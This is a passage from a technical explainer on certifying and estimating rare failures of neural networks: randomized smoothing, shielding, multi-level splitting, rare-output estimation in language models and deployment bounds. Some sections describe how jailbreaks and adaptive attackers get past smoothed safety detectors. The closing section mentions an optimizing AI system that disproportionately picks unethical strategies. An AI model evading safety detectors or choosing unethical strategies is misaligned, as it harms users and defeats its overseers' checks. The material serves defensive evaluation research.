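The proof looks for the classifier whose vote would suffer most from an attack. An attacker who moves the input by $\delta$ also moves the centre of the noise by $\delta$. Of all the classifiers that give the winning label a probability of $p_A$ around $x$, the one that loses most from this shift has a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even then, the label keeps a probability of

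$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, a shift of 0.5 leaves the winning label with at least 90.8% of the vote.

The same expression gave the distance to the nearest error for an ordinary network with a flat boundary. For a vote, a flat boundary is the worst case, so for any $f$ the expression is a lower bound on the distance at which the vote changes. No larger bound can be proved from $p_A$ alone, because a flat-boundary classifier can have the same $p_A$ and its vote changes just beyond the certified distance.

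Smoothing also limits the slope in the way described above. Cohen and colleagues cite later work showing that $\Phi^{-1}$ of any label's vote share changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, however steep the original network is.

### What the smoothing certificate covers

The certificate applies to the vote $g$, not to the original network $f$. Suppose $f$ is wrong only inside a ball of radius 0.01, centred 0.1 away from an image with 3,072 input values. Random noise almost never lands in that ball, so $p_A$ is almost 1 and the vote has a large certified radius. But $f$ still gives a wrong answer 0.09 away from the image. Anyone who certifies $g$ but deploys $f$, perhaps because it is faster, has no guarantee.

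*Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (2026) lists a key limitation of its smoothing method. A smoothed model cannot replace the original in a simulation of a physical system that must keep the original model's exact predictions.

The vote also has to be accurate, and ordinary networks often misclassify very noisy images because they weren't trained on any. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained $f$ on noisy images. The table shows their results for ImageNet. An image counts as certified if the vote was correct and the certified radius was at least the one listed.

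| Noise level σ | Accuracy of the vote without an attack | Radius | Certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 1 | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 2 | 19% |
| 1 | 44% | 3 | 12% |

A perturbation of length 1 can change a thousand colour values by eight brightness levels each. Certifying a larger radius requires stronger noise, which destroys more of the image and lowers accuracy. Later methods improved on these figures by removing the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classification.

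Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a large network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower limit for its probability. The certificate has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. *LipNeXt* argues that even this is too high for security-critical uses that need absolute guarantees. The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all 100,000 copies get the winning label, the certified radius is about $3.8\sigma$, even when the true radius is infinite.

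Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images this way takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, and proposes training a second network to predict the results of the vote. A prediction without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds, because 100 copies are usually enough.

An attacker can still prevent the program from classifying an input inside the certified radius. If a perturbation brings the vote close to a tie, a program with a limited number of samples cannot determine which label is ahead, so it returns no label. The system then needs a safe response for these inputs.

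### Smoothing with many inputs

The limit on changes to each colour value shrinks as the number of inputs $n$ grows, even though the formula for the certified distance doesn't contain $n$. Changing all $n$ values by $\eta$ moves the image by $\eta\sqrt n$, so a certified distance of 1.16 covers changes of up to $1.16/\sqrt n$ in every value. This is about five brightness levels for CIFAR-10 and less than one for ImageNet images with 150,528 values.

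Changing the type of noise doesn't help much. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020) finds the same dependence on $n$ for a wide range of other noise distributions. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) extends the limit to every smoothing method that uses only the probability of a correct answer under noise. No such method can certify a useful share of images against changes larger than the order of $1/\sqrt n$ per value, or larger than constant order in straight-line distance.

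*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) builds on a related bound for any symmetric noise, which limits the certified distance to roughly $5/\sqrt n$ times the length of the noise. Gaussian noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt n$, so its bound is about $5\sigma$ and does not shrink as $n$ grows. The limit therefore depends on how much noise can be added to an image before the classifier can no longer recognise it. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information and the noise partly averages out. If so, $\sigma$ and the certified distance could both increase with resolution.

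A certificate could also use more information about the classifier than a single probability. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites work that certified larger distances by using the slope of the vote. But methods that use extra information can be slow. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* describes one as 100 times slower than methods that use only the probability.

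Sutton and colleagues make a more basic objection to defences that use random noise. If the violation fraction is exponentially small in $n$, a program needs exponentially many samples to find even one violation. They conclude that no such method can reliably detect or prevent attacks with a reasonable amount of computation.

This is correct for a tester who wants to show that the original network has no violations nearby. It doesn't defeat smoothing, because the vote works without finding the violations. Rare violations receive too few votes to change the result. Cohen and colleagues describe the large random perturbations as drowning out the small adversarial ones. They used 100,000 samples per image for both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although ImageNet images have 49 times as many input values.

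Smoothing also uses much longer perturbations than those for which violations are exponentially rare. With 3,072 inputs and $\sigma=0.5$, a typical perturbation has length 27.7. If an image lies 0.5 from a flat boundary, 16% of these perturbations cross it, which is easy to measure. Cohen and colleagues prove that with a flat boundary, the vote agrees with the original classifier everywhere and the certified distance equals the true distance to the boundary. We can therefore use random noise to measure the distance to a flat boundary if the noise is about $\sqrt n$ times as long as that distance.

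The objection is stronger as a point about accuracy, because the ImageNet table above shows a drop similar to the one Sutton and colleagues saw after training on strong noise.

### Certificates for language models

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise does not apply directly to text, because text consists of separate symbols. Smoothing methods for language models instead randomly remove, mask or replace tokens (words or parts of words).

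Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, apply this to a safety detector, a model that rates requests as harmful or harmless. In one version, the program masks each token independently with probability $\beta$ and averages the detector's ratings over many masked copies. Suppose that an attacker replaces $d$ tokens in a harmful request. With probability $\beta^d$, the masks hide all $d$ of them, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. If the average rating was $q$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the attack can therefore lower it to no less than

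$$q-(1-\beta^{d}).$$

With 90% of tokens masked, even a detector that gives every masked copy the highest rating stays above 0.5 for only six replaced tokens. A detector given only a tenth of a request will often fail to detect that it is harmful, so $q$ is lower and the certificate covers fewer tokens.

The researchers prove that replacing tokens with random ones gives certificates at least as strong as masking them does for the same $q$. With random replacement, they certified a detector based on OpenAI's GPT-4o against an average of 2.02 changed tokens anywhere in a request from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. For a detector based on Meta's Llama-3-8B, the average was 6.41 tokens when the attacker could change only a suffix.

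These are worst-case guarantees, but they cover only very small changes and only the smoothed detector. They don't show that the language model behind it would refuse a request the detector missed. Chen and colleagues explain how the same mathematics could certify a model's output, but expect this to be difficult in practice.

Other certificates depend on assumptions about the attack. The SmoothLLM defence randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt and combines the responses. Its guarantee assumes that an attack always fails once $k$ or more characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. It proposes the weaker assumption that an attack fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ once $k$ or more characters have changed, and uses tests with two known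 attacks to estimate how the success rate declines. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it doesn't cover the worst case, because a new attack might tolerate random changes better.

### Proving part of the region

Certificates can also help when a network is known to have violations. The exact counting algorithm gives a proof for every violation-free piece it finds, so together these pieces form a partial certificate. For the two-input network, this certificate would cover 12.3% of the grid points.

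Marzari and colleagues suggest using the list of violating inputs for shielding, which means blocking unsafe actions while the system runs. The system checks whether each input lies in a certified box. If it does, the system uses the network's answer. Otherwise it switches to a fallback, such as stopping the robot. If the fallback is safe, the combined system has no violations in the region.

Here, the violation fraction sets a minimum for how often the system must use the fallback, rather than measuring the danger. If violations fill 2% of the region and inputs are uniformly distributed over it, the fallback must handle at least 2% of inputs. An attacker can still choose inputs that trigger the fallback every time, which may be a serious nuisance even when the fallback is safe.

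If the verifier runs out of time on a box before finishing the exact count, the system can treat the whole box as unsafe. This makes the fallback more frequent but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) examines a design of this kind for aircraft collision avoidance. A table gives the correct advice, but even a heavily reduced version takes up more than 2 gigabytes, and current flight computers have only a few hundred megabytes of memory. A neural network can store most of the table in compressed form. A violation here is an input on which the network's advice differs from the table's.

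An earlier study of the design fixed the speeds of both aircraft and the time to their closest approach, and divided the remaining three-dimensional region into 304,000 boxes. A fast verifier checked each box, and two slower ones tried the boxes it could not settle. If all three failed to confirm that the network agreed with the table in a box, the system stored the table's entry for that box. In flight, the system looks for a stored entry first and runs the network only if there is none. The two best networks agreed with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%, and their stored corrections took only 162 and 39 kilobytes. The combined system always agrees with the table in the region studied.

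Christensen and colleagues tested many more network designs, but checked each one only at the points of a grid. Their best networks were right on at least 97% of the data, and stored corrections handled the remaining errors, so the result is correct at every grid point. As they note, this differs from a proof for whole boxes, which also covers the inputs between grid points. A grid check would be enough if the aircraft's software rounded every input to a grid point before running the network, but otherwise violations could remain between grid points.

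### Boxes that are only probably safe

Proving every box can take hours even for small networks. The method in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, called ε-ProVe, replaces each proof with random sampling:

1. Draw 3,500 random inputs from the box.
2. If all of them satisfy the property, list the box as safe. If all of them violate it, list the box as unsafe.
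3. Otherwise, cut the box in half and repeat the process on both halves, down to a minimum size.

If violations make up more than a fraction $1-R$ of a box, the chance that $N$ samples all miss them is below $R^N$. With $R=0.995$ and $N=3{,}500$, this bound is about one in 40 million. Even over 10,000 boxes, the chance of at least one such miss remains below 0.1%.

On one network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to list boxes covering 78.5% of the region as safe, while the exact count took almost four hours and found that 79.1% was safe. But each box listed as safe may still contain violations in up to 0.5% of its volume. A run-time check that relies on these boxes will let those violations through, and an attacker can look for them with a gradient search. Splitting the region into smaller boxes doesn't help, because the 0.5% allowance applies to each box separately.

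*Designing Control Barrier Function via Probabilistic Enumeration for Safe Reinforcement Learning Navigation* (2025) uses this kind of enumeration to protect a moving robot. It lists regions where the robot is likely to collide, treats the rest as safe, and builds a control barrier function, a rule that corrects any action that would take the robot out of the safe set. If sampling missed a small dangerous region, the rule treats that region as safe and does not steer the robot away from it.

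A designer can use ε-ProVe to propose safe boxes quickly by sampling, then run an exact verifier to check whether each one is free of violations. In the ε-ProVe paper, an exact verifier confirmed the results for two networks where the method had listed the whole region as a single safe box. Any box that fails the check can go to the fallback.

Splitting works best with few inputs, because halving every input's range once produces 32 boxes with five inputs but about $10^{925}$ with 3,072. Systems with a few sensor readings can therefore use partial certificates of this kind, while large image classifiers usually need smoothing or a built-in slope limit.

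## How small a violation fraction can be demonstrated?

The smallest violation fraction a tester can demonstrate depends on how many inputs they can test and what they are willing to assume. Independent random draws require very few assumptions, but $N$ draws without a violation only show that the fraction is probably below about $3/N$. Other methods produce estimates as small as $10^{-100}$, but these are much harder to check.

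### Plain sampling

Recall that $N$ independent draws all miss the violations with probability $(1-p)^N$. If a tester's draws do all miss, the upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}.$$

At 95% confidence, a million random draws without a violation give an upper limit of $3\times10^{-6}$ on the violation fraction, and ten billion give $3\times10^{-10}$. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only raises the limit from $3/N$ to $6.9/N$, where $N$ is the number of draws, but lowering the limit by a factor of ten takes ten times as many draws. If a draw violates the property and the developer retrains the network, the count restarts from zero because the earlier draws tested a different network.

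The formula is the same for every network, but larger networks take longer to run. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, needed about three minutes for ten billion draws on a network with six inputs, and about an hour for five million draws on an image classifier with two million weights. At the classifier's speed, reaching a limit of $10^{-10}$ would take 250 days.

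Measuring a violation fraction $p$ takes more draws than bounding it. With $N$ draws, the relative error is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so an estimate accurate to within about 10% needs around 100 violations, which takes about $100/p$ draws.

### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers encountered the same limit with ordinary software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be at most $10^{-9}$. A system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of $10^{10}$ hours, or over a million years, before it fails. Even with 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

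If the software processes ten inputs a second, the failure probability per input must be at most $2.78\times10^{-15}$. By the $3/N$ rule, demonstrating this requires testing about $1.1\times10^{15}$ inputs without a failure.

Butler and Finelli also examined two ways to claim high reliability with less testing. One extrapolates from the rate at which a program improves as its developers repair faults. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If this trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

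The other approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and let the versions vote. The vote fails only if at least two versions fail on the same input, which is extremely rare if they fail independently. But suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failure, and someone who assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low. In Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 versions of one program, versions failed together far more often than independence predicts.

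Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concludes that the reliability anyone can claim with scientific justification is "relatively modest".

The argument is weaker for small neural networks. Butler and Finelli assume that tests run at about the speed of real operation, or slower if checking the answers takes time. A small network can run much faster than that, and a program can check a formally stated property. At the speed of the six-input network, $1.1\times10^{15}$ draws would take about 225 days on the same hardware, and less with more machines. But the result would apply only to the network, not the rest of the system, and only to the input distribution the tester sampled.

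### Multi-level splitting

Multi-level splitting can estimate much smaller fractions by breaking one rare event into a series of common ones. Physicists developed it in the 1950s to estimate how often particles pass through a barrier, and Webb and colleagues adapted it to neural networks. With their settings, the procedure has five steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random inputs from the region and compute their scores.
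2. Set a level that the highest-scoring tenth of the inputs reach, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 inputs again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that leaves the region or lowers the score below the level.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the level reaches zero.

For levels $L_0=-\infty<L_1<\dots<L_K=0$, the violation fraction is the product

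$$p=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\,[\,s(x)\ge L_k\;\mid\;s(x)\ge L_{k-1}\,].$$

Every factor except the last is one tenth. A fraction of $3\times10^{-8}$ therefore takes seven levels at one tenth and a final level at three tenths. A fraction of $10^{-100}$ takes about 100 levels. At ten million runs of the network per level, that is a billion runs, whereas plain sampling would need around $10^{100}$. When the estimate is above zero, the procedure also ends with a set of violating inputs, which prove that the property fails.

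Webb and colleagues tested the method on the six-input network, which predicts whether two cars will collide. The benchmark has 500 properties, and a verifier had already shown that 172 of them have violations and 328 do not. Plain sampling with ten billion draws per property found no violations for eight of these 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, typically in about three seconds per property. Both methods returned zero for the other 328.

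The eight misses show that ten billion draws without a violation can't establish that a region has none, even with only six inputs. They are consistent with the $3/N$ rule, because the violation fractions for those properties may well be below $3\times10^{-10}$.

### How accurate is a tiny estimate?

The product is correct on average if the copies at each level are a fair random sample of all inputs above that level. Copies that take too few steps stay close to the survivors they came from, and the resulting errors can build up over many levels. For example, if each of 100 factors is 2% too high, the product is about seven times the true value.

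More steps reduce this bias. For MNIST images, 250 steps per level gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 high accuracy. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many input values, needed more steps, and the number of steps mattered most for the rarest violations.

Webb and colleagues could compare their estimates with plain sampling only where violations were fairly common. For rarer violations, their evidence is that the estimates settled as the number of steps increased and that 30 repeated runs agreed closely. This is reassuring, but all the runs could have missed the same violations. For example, the region might contain two patches of violations, with the score rising towards one from most of the region but towards the other only from close by. Nearly all the copies would then move towards the first patch in every run, and the estimate would leave out the second even if it were larger.

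### Why an estimate of zero is not a certificate

If a region contains no violations, the level never reaches zero and the procedure could run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a cut-off, and return zero. In an experiment on MNIST, they set the cut-off at $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$.

This is less strict than it sounds, because in high dimensions a cube's volume shrinks quickly as its width does. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a cube of violations 73% as wide as the region in every direction would fill only about $e^{-250}$ of it. For a CIFAR-10 image, the cube could be 92% as wide and fill about the same fraction. Splitting would also return zero for the linear score on a box with 3,072 inputs, even though a single gradient step finds a violation there.

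Splitting can also return zero when the true fraction is above the cut-off. For example, it would miss the violations behind the signature backdoor, which fill about $10^{-77}$ of the region, because the score there is flat.

Across a test set, the share of images with an estimate of zero is an upper limit on the share without violations, because every other image has a known violation. In the MNIST experiment, Webb and colleagues examined a network as it was trained with a method that can also certify individual images, and the share of certified images gives a lower limit on the same quantity. For perturbations of up to 0.2 or 0.3 per pixel, the certification method ran out of memory, so only the upper limit was available.

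Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable when there is "an explicit and effective adversary". The distance to the closest violation may then matter more than how common violations are, and the violations may make up a smaller fraction of inputs than the cut-off or have no volume at all. They recommend the method for violations that arise by chance and for networks too large to verify.

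### Counting with a guarantee

CountingProVe, the approximate counting method that Marzari and colleagues used on the ACAS Xu networks, gives limits that hold with a known probability, without assumptions about the score. It repeatedly cuts the region in two and keeps one side at random until the remaining piece is small enough to count exactly. It then scales the count up to the whole region by doubling it once for each cut.

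The cuts aim to put equal numbers of violations on each side, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this. Each violation has a one-in-two chance of surviving each cut, so the scaled-up count is correct on average. The algorithm then multiplies the result by $2^{-\beta}$, which makes it slightly too low on average. By Markov's inequality, the chance that it exceeds the true fraction is at most $2^{-\beta}$. The algorithm repeats the whole procedure $t$ times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all $t$ results are too high. It is therefore a correct lower limit with probability at least

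$$1-2^{-\beta t}.$$

Marzari and colleagues use $\beta=0.02$ and $t=350$. A single result could be too high up to 98.6% of the time, but the smallest of 350 is too high less than 0.8% of the time. To get an upper limit on violations, they calculate a lower limit for the safe share of the region in the same way and subtract it from 1. (Each limit therefore holds with more than 99% probability, but the argument guarantees only 98.4% for both together.)

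In their main results, the intervals are 2.4 to 4.8 percentage points wide, which is too wide to support a claim that violations fill less than a millionth of the region. Some of the width comes from $\beta$. Suppose a network has no violations and every cut divides the region exactly in half. Each repetition then estimates the safe share as $2^{-0.02}$, or 98.6%, so the upper limit on the violation fraction is 1.4%.

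Lowering this limit to one in a million would require a $\beta$ of about $1.4\times10^{-6}$ and, for the same confidence, nearly five million repetitions. The ACAS Xu runs took about four hours each, so the repetitions would take more than six years. Plain sampling gives the same limit at 99% confidence after 4.6 million draws without a violation, which takes seconds on a network this small. CountingProVe is therefore a poor way to demonstrate that violations are very rare.

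### Rare outputs of language models

Splitting relies on small random steps, which aren't possible with text. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared other methods on three small models with one, two and four layers. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Spanish words, and estimated how often each model would choose a particular next token.

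The chosen tokens had probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Wu and Hilton measured these probabilities by running each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about four billion. The methods could use only about $2^{16}$ runs, or 65,536, which is usually too few for plain sampling to produce the token even once.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. They draw inputs from another distribution $q$, under which the target token $t$ is more common, and correct for the change:

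$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{D(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf 1[M(x)=t]\right].$$

Here $M(x)$ is the token the model outputs, and $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. An input that is 1,000 times more likely under $q$ than under $D$ gets a weight of 1/1,000. One version of the method chooses each input token independently, using gradients to favour tokens that raise the target's score. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can account for combinations of tokens.

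The other two methods don't need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, then calculates how often the gap would close. The second, quadratic logit decomposition, records the model's internal values just before the output. It splits each record into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 records into four billion artificial ones. This assumes the two parts are independent, and the same kind of assumption fails for separately written programs.

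Wu and Hilton report squared errors in the logarithm of the probability. The table converts their averages into the typical factor by which an estimate was too high or too low.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
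| Importance sampling, random walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

Even the best method is typically wrong by a factor of about five on the largest model. In practice the errors would probably be larger, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the known probabilities of other tokens. Someone who needs these methods wouldn't know those probabilities.

Importance sampling also fails if nobody can find an input that produces the target. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that is infeasible to reverse. No search would find an input that produces a given code, yet the code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the outputs as random. For this reason, they are still interested in methods that use the model's internal values, even though those methods have larger errors.

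### Scoring the estimates

How a tester should compare such methods depends partly on which errors matter most. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a penalty for an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$:

$$\int_{p}^{\hat p}(t-p)\,(t+c)^{-a}\,dt.$$

It is a proper scoring rule, so reporting an honest best estimate minimises the expected penalty. The small constant $c$ keeps the penalty finite when a method returns zero, so the methods no longer need adjusting beforehand. The exponent $a$ sets how heavily underestimates are penalised relative to overestimates. If $c$ is negligible, $a=1.5$ penalises an estimate ten times too low as much as one ten times too high. At $a=2$, the penalty for the low estimate is almost five times that for the high one.

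Parulekar and Liu also adapted multi-level splitting to language models by applying it to the internal values, which can change in small steps. On the four-layer model at $a=1.5$, splitting had an average penalty of 28, compared with 47 for the older quadratic logit decomposition. At $a=2$, splitting had the larger penalty, 4,547 compared with 857. Quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate, which is the safer error for someone checking for catastrophic failures.

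Their repeated runs show that agreement between runs can be misleading. In each setting, the estimates for a given token typically varied by a factor of 1.3 or less from run to run, but the errors varied far more from token to token, with a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude for splitting and 0.6 to 1.8 for quadratic logit decomposition.

Splitting needs a formula for how the internal values vary, and the choice of formula can greatly affect the estimate. In a test with 12 hexadecimal targets, using a normal distribution made 11 of the estimates at least 1,000 times too low. A distribution with more extreme values produced no errors that large. Parulekar and Liu therefore present their method as a way to estimate risk, not to certify safety.

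The reference probabilities are uncertain too. A token with probability $10^{-9}$ appears only about four times in $2^{32}$ draws, so its estimated probability has a relative error of about 48%. That error is small compared with the methods' own errors, but it makes comparisons on the rarest tokens less reliable.

All these results concern single tokens from small models. Parulekar and Liu describe a newer method by Rico Angell and colleagues for estimating how often a model gives a harmful response to a fixed prompt. The method makes harmful responses more common by altering the model's internal values, then corrects for the change with importance sampling.

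### Forecasting from smaller samples

A developer may also want to know how bad the worst query will be in a set too large to test. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same query can produce a safe response one time and a harmful one another. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour the query's elicitation probability. They found that the highest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set.

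In their model, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of that probability by the same factor. Suppose the highest elicitation probability is $10^{-6}$ among 100 queries and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000. The magnitude of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps falling by a third, it will be 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000, giving probabilities of 0.2% and 1.7%.

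The forecast uses only the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test set, so it is sensitive to chance. If the riskiest query in 1,000 had a probability of $10^{-4.5}$ instead of $10^{-4}$, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be 0.3% instead of 1.7%.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using two Anthropic models from 2024 and their base versions. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were that close 86% of the time.

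The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a standard distribution to all the queries. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

These forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, so they don't cover attackers who adapt their queries to the model's responses.

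## What does the fraction say about how often a deployed system will fail?

A violation fraction puts an upper limit on how often a deployed system will fail only if no input is much more likely in use than it was in the test. The density ratio measures how many times more likely an input is in use. If this ratio is at most 100 for every input, the failure probability is at most 100 times the violation fraction. If the ratio has no upper limit, a system with a tiny violation fraction could still fail constantly in use.

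### From the test to deployment

Let $P$ be the reference distribution, from which the tester drew inputs, and let $Q$ be the deployment distribution. If $V$ is the set of violations, then $P(V)$ is the violation fraction and $Q(V)$ is the probability that an input in use causes a violation. Suppose that $Q(x)\le C\,P(x)$ for every input $x$. Adding up the probabilities of all the violations gives

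$$Q(V)=\sum_{x\in V}Q(x)\;\le\;\sum_{x\in V}C\,P(x)=C\,P(V).$$

For a continuous region, integrals of densities replace the sums.

With a violation fraction of $10^{-6}$ and $C=100$, the failure probability is at most $10^{-4}$ per input. A system that handles a million inputs a day would fail at most 100 times a day on average, compared with once a day if its inputs came from the reference distribution. Any uncertainty in the measured fraction is also multiplied by $C$.

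*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues, 2018) derives this bound for rare events in general and calls it crude because it uses only the largest ratio. But no better bound follows from $C$ alone, because a deployment distribution could make every violation exactly $C$ times as likely, and the failure probability would then equal $C\,P(V)$.

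The ratio may exceed $C$ for a few inputs, or some inputs may fall outside the tested region. If such inputs make up a share $s$ of deployed inputs, the bound becomes $C\,P(V)+s$. In the example, a share of 1% would raise the limit from 100 failures a day to 10,100.

### When the ratio has no upper limit

Suppose a tester measures a violation fraction of $10^{-6}$ under Gaussian noise, but in deployment a faulty sensor shifts the noise by one standard deviation in some direction. The density ratio grows without limit in that direction, so the bound above is useless.

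A weaker bound uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, also called relative entropy, which is the average of the logarithm of the density ratio over the inputs in use. It can be finite even when the largest ratio is not. A result by Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, includes the bound

$$Q(V)\;\le\;\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)+\ln 2}{\ln\big(1/P(V)\big)}.$$

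To prove it, replace each input with a yes/no answer to whether it is a violation. This discards information, so it cannot increase the divergence between the two distributions. Therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q,P)\;\ge\;Q(V)\ln\frac{Q(V)}{P(V)}+\big(1-Q(V)\big)\ln\frac{1-Q(V)}{1-P(V)}\;\ge\;Q(V)\ln\frac{1}{P(V)}-\ln 2.$$

The last step holds because the entropy of a yes/no answer is at most $\ln 2$. Rearranging gives the bound.

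For the faulty sensor, the divergence is 0.5 and the bound is 8.6%, which is far too pessimistic. The true worst case for a shift of this size is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(10^{-6})+1)$, or 0.0087%, by the formula behind randomized smoothing.

The entropy bound is weak because the divergence is an average, which can stay small even when a small share of inputs has become far more likely. For example, at a violation fraction of $10^{-6}$, the divergence would be only about 1 if 9.5% of the inputs in use were violations and the rest followed the reference distribution. Lowering the violation fraction tightens the bound very slowly, since halving the bound means going from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$. The bound is useful when only the divergence is known and a limit of a few per cent is good enough. At a fraction of $10^{-6}$, it gives no information once the divergence exceeds about 13.

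Dupuis and colleagues also derive bounds between these two extremes. With $r(x)$ for the density ratio and any $\alpha>1$,

$$Q(V)\;\le\;P(V)^{1-1/\alpha}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[r(x)^{\alpha}\big]\Big)^{1/\alpha}.$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the formula gives more weight to rare inputs with very high ratios and approaches $C\,P(V)$. The best $\alpha$ for the faulty sensor is about 5.3.

| What the tester knows about the shift | Upper limit on the failure probability |
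|---|---|
| The largest density ratio (infinite) | None |
| The KL divergence (0.5) | 8.6% |
| The averages of powers of the ratio | 0.012% |
| The exact size of the shift | 0.0087% |

The better bounds require knowing how often rare inputs occur in deployment. A modest sample of logged inputs cannot show this, because rare inputs, like violations, seldom appear in one.

### Attackers who select from random draws

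Imagine an attacker who draws $k$ random inputs from the reference distribution and submits the one with the highest score. The attack succeeds only if at least one of the draws is a violation, so its success probability is

$$1-\big(1-P(V)\big)^k\;\le\;k\,P(V).$$

At a fraction of $10^{-6}$, an attacker with 1,000 draws succeeds at most 0.1% of the time.

This is the density-ratio bound with $C=k$. Developers use the same kind of selection, called best-of-$n$, to improve language models. The model generates $n$ responses, and a program returns the one with the highest reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) shows that the density ratio of a response is $n\,F^{\,n-1}$, where $F$ is the probability that a random response's reward is no higher than this one's. Since $F$ is at most 1, the ratio never exceeds $n$.

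The entropy bound would be much looser here. A standard formula gives best-of-$n$ a KL divergence of $\ln n-(n-1)/n$, or 5.9 for 1,000 draws, which limits the attacker's success to 48% instead of 0.1%. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the formula can also greatly overstate the divergence, because the true value levels off while the formula's value keeps growing with $n$.

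A gradient search has no such cap on the density ratio. From a given starting point, it may always end at the same input. That input has probability zero under a continuous reference distribution, so the ratio is then infinite. With the linear score on a box, one gradient step reaches violations that best-of-$k$ would practically never find.

Limiting the number of queries doesn't restore the cap either. An attacker who can see the score can work out how it changes with each pixel of a small image from a few thousand queries. The bound of $k$ times the fraction applies only to attackers who choose among independent random draws.

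### Quantilizers

Strong selection can be dangerous even when nobody is trying to cause a failure. *An Unethical Optimization Principle* (Beale, Battey et al., 2019) considers an AI system that picks the strategy with the highest risk-adjusted return. Even if only a small proportion of the available strategies are unethical, under mild conditions the system is disproportionately likely to pick one of them unless its objective accounts for the risk of doing so.

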